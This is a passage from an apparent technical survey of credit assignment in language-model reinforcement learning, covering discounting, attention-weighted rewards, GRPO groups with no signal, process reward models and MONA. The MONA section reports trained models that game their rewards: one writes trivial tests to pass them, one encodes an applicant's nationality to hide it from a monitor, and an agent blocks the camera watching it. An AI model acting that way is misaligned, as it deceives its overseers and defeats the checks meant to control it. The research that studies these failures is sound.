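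The same formulas usually contain a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Lambert reports that nearly all RLHF systems set it to 1, so later rewards are not reduced. With a factor of 0.99, the first of 1,000 tokens would get about 0.004% of the final reward, only because it came first. He suggests that discounting may become relevant again for models that take many separate actions, such as running programs and browsing websites.

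### Dividing the score by attention

When the score comes from a reward model, it can also be divided among the output's tokens using the model's attention weights. These are the numbers that a transformer, the standard type of language-model network, uses at each position to combine information from other positions. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) took the weights from the last layer at the point where the reward model predicts its score. They averaged them over the parallel parts of that layer and rescaled them so that the weights on the output's tokens add up to 1. Each token receives its weight times the score. With a score of 2 and weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, three tokens receive 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. The method needs no further labels and almost no extra computing, because the reward model calculates these weights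 anyway. Chan and colleagues found faster and more stable learning in three test settings, including dialogue.

They also argue that the best policy stays the same. The shares of each output add up to its original score, so the ranking of complete outputs does not change. If the algorithm also gives the full score at the end, every total doubles, which also preserves the ranking. However, the weights are known only when the text is complete, so a late token can change the reward of an earlier one. A training algorithm that credits each token only with the rewards from its own position onward misses this effect. The proof treats the rest of the output as fixed by the text so far, which is true if the policy always picks its most likely token, but not if it samples.

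Attention weights also show where the reward model drew its information, not what was good. They are never negative, so every share of the reward has the same sign as the overall score. A wrong step in a high-scoring solution therefore still earns a positive reward, possibly a large one. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) continues this line of work with explainability methods, which estimate how much each token contributed to a score.

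### The KL penalty as a reward at every step

Even without such methods, many systems already have a reward at every token. The logarithm in the KL penalty is a sum over tokens, so the algorithm can deduct from each token's reward

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\rho(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

At $\beta$ = 0.1, a token loses 0.07 if its probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.50 and gains 0.07 if its probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. Chan and colleagues point out that these amounts contain no information about how to earn a better score.

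How the penalty is applied still affects how credit is divided among tokens. PPO usually deducts it token by token, so a token's advantage reflects the deductions for that token and later ones, but not earlier ones. Methods that treat the output as one action can add up the deductions and subtract the total from the final reward, so the total affects every token's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* put the penalty in the training loss instead, so the advantages don't include it.

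### Cheap labels, little information

According to Lambert, most systems for RLHF and RLVR assign rewards to whole outputs. The main advantage is that this requires only a known answer or one comparison between two replies, whereas feedback on each step, as Chan and colleagues note, takes much more detailed human labelling. A whole-output reward also lets the model use any method. A solution that takes an unexpected approach, or makes a mistake and repairs it, gets the same reward as a textbook proof. However, a correct answer reached through bad reasoning gets that reward too.

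A single reward for a whole output provides very little information. However long the output is, a reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and only 0.29 bits if the policy succeeds 5% of the time. Such rewards also make individual updates noisy because they give no partial credit. Learning what each token is worth therefore takes many outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes feedback on whole outputs as sparse, but adds that choices that often occur in preferred outputs still accumulate credit over time.

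### Groups with no signal

If all outputs in a group earn the same reward, GRPO gives every one of them an advantage of 0. The prompt then contributes nothing except through a KL penalty, if there is one. For a policy that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that four outputs all succeed or all fail, and so give no signal, is 12.5% at $p$ = 0.5 but 81% at $p$ = 0.05 or 0.95. Sixty-four outputs reduce the 81% to 4%, but a problem that the policy solves once in a thousand attempts still gives no signal 94% of the time.

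Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four outputs while training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Every output failed in 54.75% of the groups and every output succeeded in 14.5%, so the model learned nothing from 69% of them. At the original model's average success rate of about 25%, the formula gives only 32%. The measured share is higher because there are many problems that a given model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, which the average success rate doesn't show.

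They then replaced the group average with a fixed standard, giving +1 to every correct output and −1 to every wrong one. With groups of four, this raised average test accuracy from 25.5% to 73.8%, while a version of GRPO reached 28.4%. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%. Theory would suggest a smaller gap for groups of four, because a fixed baseline does not change the direction of the expected update, and Nie and colleagues calculate that at a success rate of 25% their method's average update is only 1.4 times as large. They conclude that the number of groups with any signal matters more than the average size of the update. *DeepSeekMath* reported 88.2% on the same test for a smaller model in 2024, so part of the gain from 25.5% may also have come from learning to present answers in a form the checker accepts.

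*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance at a checkpoint and the number of problems on which all its outputs failed. This is weak evidence that missing signals do harm, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

The same problem also arises in safety training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that a group gives no reward signal when all its replies are equally unsafe. Its GRPO training used 30 prompts about 80 times each, so prompts could stop contributing one after another until only a few still affected the updates. This is a proposed explanation for the results, because the study did not report how many groups gave no signal.

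A common remedy, introduced by the training system DAPO in 2025, is to discard groups with identical rewards and sample other prompts until the batch is full. This requires extra generation and provides no training on the hardest problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another method, RL-ZVP, which computes advantages for such groups from the policy's uncertainty at each token. PPO avoids the strict form of the problem because a value estimate of 0.3 followed by a reward of 0 gives a negative total even if every other output also failed.

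Unlike these remedies, *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the policy the opening of a correct reference solution and lets it write the rest. The length of the opening controls the difficulty, and the signal is strongest when about half of the attempts succeed. The paper used a set of hard problems of which ordinary GRPO solved only about 35%, even with 16 attempts at each.

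## Rewards for single steps

A developer can give partial credit by dividing an output into steps and rewarding each one. A step is usually a line or paragraph of reasoning, or a single action when the model uses tools. Partial credit can distinguish between outputs in a group even when they all earn the same overall reward. Methods differ widely in what the step reward measures.

### When the reward comes and what it depends on

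A reward can come once at the end or after every step. Separately, it can depend on the final result or on the reasoning. People often run these two choices together, but all four combinations exist:

| | Depends on the final result | Depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One number at the end | A program checks the answer and returns 1 or 0 | A teacher reads a whole proof and gives it one mark |
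| A number at each step | A network that learned only from final answers estimates, after each step, how likely the solution is to succeed | A person marks each line as right or wrong |

The network in the lower left cell causes most of the confusion. Researchers call it a process reward model because it scores every step, but its training data had no labels for whether each step was sound. If bad reasoning often led to correct answers in that data, the network gives bad reasoning high scores.

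### What a step reward can mean

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 15 pens and 20 loose pens, and the prompt asks for the total. The policy writes three steps:

1. "The boxes hold 12 × 15 pens."
2. "12 × 15 = 170."
3. "Check: 10 × 15 = 150 and 2 × 15 = 30, so it is 180."

It still has to add the 20 loose pens. If the policy solves this problem half the time, three possible step rewards might look like this:

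| Step | Correct so far | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | – | 0.5 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2 (the slip) | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 (the repair) | 0 | 0.9 | +0.7 |

"Correct so far" applies to the whole text up to that point, so the slip still counts after the repair. A marker who judged each line separately would give step 3 a score of 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the chance of success is the value of the text so far. A step's progress is the change in that chance, which is the step's advantage.

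A fourth possible reward is an overseer's approval. The overseer reads the step and judges whether it is a good idea before anyone knows how the solution ends. The overseer might rate step 3 highly because checking one's arithmetic is a good habit.

Researchers disagree about which of these to use. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier work used both correctness and the chance of success, but chooses progress. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues against correctness because a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to find an answer. However, both the chance of success and progress reward a false step that happens to lead to the right answer.

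### Why adding up step rewards can go wrong

Most training algorithms credit a step with the sum of the rewards that follow. If each step's reward is the chance that the solution will be correct, a solution with ten steps at 0.9 earns 9, while one with three steps at 0.9 earns 2.7. The longer solution earns more even though it is no more likely to be correct, so the policy learns to pad its solutions, for example by restating the question. Rewarding each correct step has the same flaw, since ten correct steps earn more than three.

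Rewarding progress avoids this because the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added. In the pen example, 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.4, which is the final chance of 0.9 minus the starting chance of 0.5. Extra steps that leave the chance at 0.9 add nothing to the total.

This is a case of potential-based shaping, the 1999 result mentioned earlier, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved. The reward for each step changes from $r_t$ to

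$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before step $t$. As before, the best policy stays the same if $\Phi$ depends only on the text so far and is 0 for every finished text. The discount factor $\gamma$ must also be the one used to sum the rewards, usually 1, and the policy must maximise the total reward over all steps.

If $\Phi$ is the true chance of success, it violates the condition on finished texts, because it is 1 for a finished correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. However, the progress rewards add up to the outcome reward minus the starting chance of success, so adding them to the outcome reward doubles it and subtracts a constant. This leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged but halves the weight of a KL penalty relative to the outcome reward.

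Using a learned estimate as $\Phi$ is riskier, because if the network assigns 0.9 to a finished but wrong solution, that solution keeps a bonus it doesn't deserve. Setting $\Phi$ to 0 at the end of the solution removes this bonus.

### Progress under a different policy

If progress means the change in the policy's own chance of success, adding it to the outcome reward changes only the size of the average update, not its direction. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a second policy, which they call the prover. The prover continues the solution from before and after each step, and the difference in its success rate is the reward. The credit for a step is

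$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the step, $Q^{\pi}$ is the chance that the policy in training succeeds after it, $A^{\mu}$ is the progress measured by the prover $\mu$, and $\alpha$ is a weight.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success, $p$, from 0.05 to 0.10. One possible prover makes $K$ attempts with the same policy and keeps a correct one if there is any, so its chance of success is $1-(1-p)^K$. The measured progress is how much the step raises the prover's chance. It is 0.05 with one attempt and 0.16 with four, but only 0.006 with 100, because the prover then nearly always succeeds with or without the step. Setlur and colleagues also found that a prover weaker than the policy can still help it.

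This method does not have the guarantee of the shaping theorem, because each step gets credit only for its own progress and so the values do not cancel. A large $\alpha$ therefore pulls the policy towards steps that suit the prover, though the outcome term limits this effect.

Earlier step rewards from automatic labels had improved accuracy by only 1–2% over outcome reward models, which predict whether a complete solution is correct. Setlur and colleagues report a gain of more than 6% in reinforcement learning, with five to six times fewer samples, using Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They trained networks to predict the prover's progress, so they did not have to generate new continuations at every step.

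### Approval before the results are known

The methods so far give a step credit for what happens later. This can teach a policy to set up a later reward in a way that nobody intended. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, propose to cut that connection. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, chooses each step to maximise

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

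where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards of later steps, but MONA does not. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Any valid tests receive a reward of 1. The program receives 1 if the tests are easy but only 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so easy tests score higher, at 2 versus 1.6. MONA ignores the program's reward when scoring the tests and instead adds the overseer's approval to the tests' own reward. If the approval is 0.5 for thorough tests and 0.1 for easy ones, thorough tests score higher, at 1.5 versus 1.1.

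Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, regardless of how much they covered. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but much better code. They ran each method with ten random seeds.

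Two other test settings contained a similar trap. In one, a model decided on loan applications while a monitor searched its notes for the applicant's nationality, which affected how the loan performed. Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in coded form. In the other, a simple agent moved blocks on a grid and could earn a second reward by first blocking the camera that watched it. MONA avoided the unwanted strategy in both settings, but the designers knew what the trap was, and the method is meant for harder cases where they don't.

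The approval must not depend on what actually happened after the step. This rules out step rewards based on sampled continuations. Farquhar and colleagues found that the unwanted strategies can return when approval depends on outcomes. They also proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so it may learn to make a bad step look good. MONA doesn't prevent a single bad action from earning a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user.

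A policy trained this way won't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise as good. The 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably have rejected it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

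### Human marks and sampled continuations

The most direct way to get step scores is to have people mark each step, as Uesato and colleagues did in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023. This is slow and expensive. The marks also describe the mistakes of the model that wrote the solutions. As the policy changes, it writes different text, and marking the new text costs as much as marking the old. It can also be unclear what to mark, because reasoning does not divide naturally into steps and a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025).

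Math-Shepherd, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces human labelers with sampling. It cuts a solution off after each step, has a model finish it several times and checks the final answers. A hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, while a soft label is the share that do. A network then learns to predict these labels. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires 80. Yuan and colleagues, who propose a rival method, say that Math-Shepherd takes 38.8 times as much compute as training an outcome reward model.

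The hard label can mark a mistake as good. In the pen example, the chance of success after the slip is 0.2, so the probability that at least one of eight continuations is correct is 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83, and the hard label usually marks the slip as good. The soft label is too noisy to measure small amounts of progress. With eight continuations from before step 1 and eight from after it, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, while the true progress is 0.1. A network trained on many similar steps averages out some of this noise. Soft labels are also low for correct steps in hard problems, because the model rarely solves those problems.

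ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on human marks scored 56.5, and one trained on Math-Shepherd labels scored 28.9. However, Math-Shepherd labels estimate the chance of success rather than correctness, which is what ProcessBench measures. A scorer could accurately give the repaired pen solution a 0.9 chance of success and still fail the test.

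### Step scores from log-probabilities

Step scores can also come from a language model's own probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. It raises $\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ for the reply people preferred, compared with the other one, where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ is the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues showed what this quantity means for a single token $y_t$ under the best policy $\pi^*$:

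$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\rho(y_t\mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Here $V^*$ is the value under the best policy, including the KL penalty. If the only reward comes at the end, the log ratio of every earlier token is the change in value, which is a form of progress. They also show that the model's logits can be read as a Q-function, which gives the total reward expected after each possible action.

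The value in the formula is $V^* = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_\rho[e^{r/\beta}]$, where the average is over the ways the starting model could finish the text. If the chances in the pen example are the starting model's, the three steps get +0.09, −0.41 and +0.64 at $\beta$ = 1, close to the progress in the table. At $\beta$ = 0.1, they get +0.02, −0.11 and +0.15. A small $\beta$ brings $V^*$ close to the highest reward still possible, so a slip that the model can repair lowers $V^*$ only slightly.

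Yuan and colleagues applied the idea to correct and incorrect solutions instead of pairs. They trained a scorer $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of its log ratios predicted whether the final answer was correct, then used each step's part of the sum as its score, so they needed no step labels. Using 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, they found that their scorer was better at choosing the best of 64 solutions than their own version of Math-Shepherd. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, later found the opposite with other training data. Solutions chosen by the log-ratio scorer were correct 49.6% of the time on average, compared with 53.8% for Math-Shepherd and 50.2% for taking the most common answer.

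Yuan and colleagues prove that each partial sum equals a kind of average of the scorer's totals over all possible continuations. But this identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it does not show that the step scores are accurate. They are accurate if the totals are right for every possible output, but training checks the totals only for sampled outputs. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, identify this as the main weakness. Step scores of 0, 0 and 2 have the same sum as 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so a scorer can fit the final answers while giving credit to the wrong steps, or to formatting that happens to be common in correct solutions.

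One remedy is to train the scorer to predict, at every point in a solution, whether that solution will end correctly. This training raised the ProcessBench score of the small model Qwen3-0.6B from 25.4 to 39.1. PPO's value network has essentially the same target. The chance of success depends on the policy that finishes the solution, so the scorer needs new data as that policy changes.

Cui and colleagues had already built such updates into a training method called PRIME. The policy generates several solutions to a problem, usually four, and a program checks the answers. The log-ratio scorer gives each token a reward and trains on the same solutions and results. The policy's update then combines the token rewards with the checked result. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME reached a 6.9% higher training reward than training on the checked result alone. It reached the same reward in 40% of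 the steps, although each step took 680 seconds instead of 531. In a longer run of 800 steps, its test accuracy was 3.7% higher. The scorer's accuracy rose during training when it was updated and fell when it was frozen.

These gains may come from an extra learned score for the whole output rather than from better credit for single tokens. In the simplest version that Cui and colleagues tested, each token gets the checked result plus the sum of the scorer's rewards from that token on. That sum equals the scorer's total for the whole output minus its total before the token. The earlier total doesn't depend on the token, so subtracting it affects the noise but not the average update. On average, the scorer therefore adds one learned score for the whole output. A version that used only the earlier totals, as a baseline, did much worse. This suggests that the whole-output score produced much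 of the gain, although the totals make a poor baseline for a reward of 0 or 1 because they are log odds.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME also needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. Its method instead trains the scorer on pairs of complete attempts at a task, one better than the other, and uses it to score each action.

### The weakest link

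A long argument fails if one step is wrong, which suggests judging a solution by its worst step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PURE that assigns credit this way. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score in the solution, and later steps get zero. With scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the three steps get 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Padding a solution with extra steps doesn't raise its score, because the minimum of ten scores of 0.9 is still 0.9, and one mistakenly high score can't make up for a bad step. But the correct first step gets no more credit than the error that follows it, and a later step that corrects the error gets no credit.

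Jia and colleagues use the same principle to learn the scores themselves from final answers. Their network estimates, after each step, the probability that the text so far contains an error. The simplest approach would train the highest of these probabilities to match whether the final answer was wrong. This failed in their tests. Because the complete solution is enough to predict whether the answer is wrong, the network learned to make a useful prediction only after the last step and gave trivial values before that.

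They therefore use a weighted average of the probabilities $p_t$, with weights proportional to $e^{p_t/\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ = 1, error probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 give a weighted average of 0.71, which lies between the plain average of 0.6 and the maximum of 0.9. Steps with a high error probability count most. Every step still has some weight, so the network must make useful predictions early in the solution too.

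On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 27.8 for Math-Shepherd and 32.5 for log ratios. Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on one of the test's four parts, which slightly favours their method. The method's basic assumption also fails when flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer, because every step is then labelled as sound in the training data. They have not yet used the scores as rewards, and they warn that policies trained on step scores tend to exploit the scorer's errors.

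### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

The scorers above produce a number directly, whereas a generative process reward model writes an analysis of the solution before marking each step. Two such generative models, ThinkPRM and GenPRM, were trained on analyses that larger reasoning models wrote and developers filtered using human marks or sampled continuations. Preparing these analyses adds work to training, and the generative model also has to write much more text for each solution it marks.

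Fan and colleagues removed the need for step labels. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a solution, writes an analysis, marks each step and then predicts whether the answer is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if this prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO gives the same advantage to the whole text, including the step marks, although nobody checks them. The method therefore relies on careful step checking leading to better final predictions. The table shows ProcessBench scores from their comparison.

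| Scorer | Source of training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratios, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 197,000 solutions with checked answers | 41.5 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | Human marks and a larger model | 59.1 |
| GenPRM-32B | Sampled continuations and a larger model | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 solutions with checked answers | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted only | None | 87.9 |

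A recent small model with no extra training already did better than ThinkPRM-14B, so part of the final score comes from the model that TIPS started with. The written analysis was essential, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 13.9 points with it and 0.7 when it gave only the marks. The analysis made its answers about 38 times as long, which would add a lot of computation if a training run had to mark millions of solutions.

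A model can judge whole solutions well and still mark their steps badly. When Fan and colleagues trained the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts kept improving while its step marks got worse after an early peak. They think it learned to recognise wrong solutions without finding the errors. On tasks where a model uses tools, TIPS raised the average accuracy in finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, to 49.1% at best. Models often fail such tasks by never taking a necessary action, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

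## How whole-output and step rewards compare

Step rewards give the training algorithm more information about each output than whole-output rewards do, but they take more work to produce and can be wrong in more places. Researchers have compared the two since 2022, mostly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check the steps.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

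*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first broad comparison of whole-output and step rewards on a language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. For example, one solution reached the correct answer, 12, even though it claimed that "there are 2 days in a day".

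Their form of reinforcement learning was expert iteration. The model writes many candidates, a selection rule keeps the good ones, and the model then trains on those as examples. They tried three selection rules, each with 96 candidates:

- Keep solutions with the correct final answer.
- Keep the solution that scores highest with a reward model trained on final answers.
- Write 96 versions of the next step, continue from the one that scores highest with a reward model trained on human step marks, and repeat.

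For the third rule, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The table shows the results when a reward model also helped choose among 96 solutions at test time.

| Starting model | Reward in training | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Prompted with five examples | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
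| Fine-tuned on human solutions | None | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The lower end of each range counts a mistake only if both raters saw it, and the upper end counts it if either did.

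Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome-based and process-based training give similar final-answer errors, 16.6% and 14.8% respectively. Neither model learned from step rewards. The first learned from final answers, and the second imitated human solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as process-based because they show every step. Outcome labels did require much less human writing, with one to four tokens per question for the first model and hundreds for the second.

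They also concluded that a low trace error requires step feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They based this on trace error falling from 12.4% with a reward for the final answer to 5.5% with an outcome-trained reward model and 3.8% with step scores. But the models behind the first two figures started from five examples, while the third started from human solutions. When a model that also started from human solutions was rewarded for final answers, and a reward model chose among its solutions, trace error was 3.7%. The differences among the last three rows are far smaller than the disagreement between raters. The experiment is therefore good evidence for starting from sound human solutions but weak evidence about step rewards in reinforcement learning.

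Another finding has held up better. The outcome-trained reward model was trained only on whether final answers were correct, yet its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognise a wrong step more easily than it can work out the answer. TIPS, the 2026 method described above, depends on a similar effect. Fan and colleagues say that for this effect to occur, the soundness of the steps must determine the result, and the judge must need its written analysis to predict that result. Mathematics often meets the first condition, because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting satisfaction.

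### Choosing the best of many solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, used far more labels and harder problems, taken from the MATH set of competition problems. Its models were based on GPT-4. One model wrote many solutions to each problem, a reward model picked one, and a program checked how often the chosen solution had the correct answer. The study did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions.

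People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. This kept the comparison with outcome labels simple, because an outcome label shows that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only where the first mistake is. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions were chosen because they had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, which learns more from having such mistakes corrected. In a smaller test, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

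The score of a solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. If every step has a probability of 0.98, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a thirty-step solution scores 0.55. Multiplying therefore favours short solutions, whereas adding up step scores favours long ones.

The step-trained reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat the outcome-trained model at every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew as the number increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the step-trained model chose correctly 72.9% of the time, the outcome-trained model 63.8%, and a majority vote 61.3%. However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the outcome-trained model had about ten times as many.

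Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models, in which the large step-trained model replaced the human labellers. The small reward models all trained on the same solutions, with only the labels differing. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. The large model's labels for whole solutions came second, and automatic checks of the final answer came last, since they mark a solution correct even when bad reasoning leads to the right answer. The results also suggest why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference. A few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only when there were more of them.

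Picking from a fixed set of solutions is an easier test for a reward model than supplying the reward during training, because the model that wrote the solutions wasn't trained to get high scores from it. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in whatever way raises the score, including ways that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Step scores in training

In an early test from 2023, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* used both whole-output and step reward models for reinforcement learning. Step scores improved accuracy on GSM8K but reduced it on the harder MATH problems. The results also depended heavily on how the step scores were combined into a reward.

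When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it listed process reward models, which score each step, among its unsuccessful attempts for three reasons. First, general reasoning does not divide clearly into steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned process reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the system. DeepSeek still thought these models were useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search.

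*VeriGate* (2026) repeats the third objection, on the grounds that step scorers learn from imperfect labels and are then used on text unlike their training data. Whole-output rewards are still the norm in the systems that Lambert's 2026 textbook covers. Setlur and colleagues and Cui and colleagues reported gains from step rewards, but in models of at most 27 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether step rewards also help in much larger runs. PRIME partly addresses DeepSeek's objection by continually retraining its scorer on checked answers as the policy changes.

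*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks steps with contracts instead of a learned scorer. A contract is a program derived from the declared input and output types of the operation a step uses. If an operation takes a date and returns a list of flights, the contract can test whether the input is a date and the output is a list of flights. This requires no step labels and leaves no learned score to exploit. But a search for flights on the wrong day also returns a valid list, so a contract can catch malformed steps and still miss unhelpful ones.

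### When outcome data are enough

It might seem that outcome data must always be harder to learn from, because they hide which step earned the reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions they are not much harder. They consider a fixed dataset of sequences with $H$ steps each. Every step has a true reward, but the data record only the total. The algorithm searches a set of candidate reward functions $\mathcal{R}$ for the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. With $n$ sequences, the function it finds predicts the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ with an error of at most about

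$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

Here $C$ measures how well the data cover what $\pi$ does. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of the probability that $\pi$ reaches that state and takes that action to the same probability for the policy that produced the data. The error grows as a power of the length rather than exponentially.

The proof relies on sequences that meet in the same state. Suppose many routes lead into a state and many continuations lead out of it, and the data contain them in all combinations. If the learned rewards on one route are 0.3 too high in total, they must be 0.3 too low on every continuation, or some recorded totals would not match. They must then be 0.3 too high on every other route as well. The rewards for single steps are wrong, but any new combination of a route and a continuation still gets the right total.

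A game or a robot can reach the same state in several ways, but if a language model's state is all the text so far, each state can be reached in only one way. Covering the final state then means covering the complete output. Suppose a dataset contains two equally common choices at each of 20 steps, and a new policy always makes the first choice. $C$ is 2 if the state records only the step number, but $2^{20}$, about a million, if the state is the whole text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO, where the actions are tokens. For text, their bound is therefore useful only when the new policy writes outputs that are reasonably common in the data.

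In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated more exactly how much extra data outcome labels require. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the aim is to maximise the sum, the number of outcome-labelled sequences needed for a given error grows with the fourth power of their length, so doubling the length requires 16 times as many. This is one more factor of the length than learning from a reward for every step requires, and no algorithm can avoid it. Comparisons between pairs of sequences scale with length in the same way, which matters for RLHF because its data usually consist of such comparisons.

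### When step rewards make an exponential difference

*DPO Meets PPO* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its proof treats a strong language model's log-probabilities as the true rewards. A learner submits complete outputs and receives either one reward for the whole output or one for each token. With $A$ possible tokens at each of $H$ positions, a learner that sees only whole-output rewards may have to try all $A^H$ outputs to find the best one.

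Token rewards let the learner rule out many outputs at once. The probability of a text never rises as the text gets longer. If the best output has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, the learner can reject every continuation of a text once that text's probability falls below this value. It then needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$ outputs, or $A^H$ if that is smaller. With two possible tokens ($A=2$), 20 positions ($H=20$) and a best output whose probability is at least 1/8 ($\xi=3$), the learner needs at most 16 outputs instead of about a million.

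The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions:

| | Jia, Rakhlin and Xie | *DPO Meets PPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A fixed dataset that covers good behaviour | None; the learner starts from scratch |
| Generalisation | What the learner finds out about one sequence applies to others | Whole-output rewards say nothing about other outputs |
| Step rewards | The separate parts of the total | A strong model's exact judgement of every partial text |

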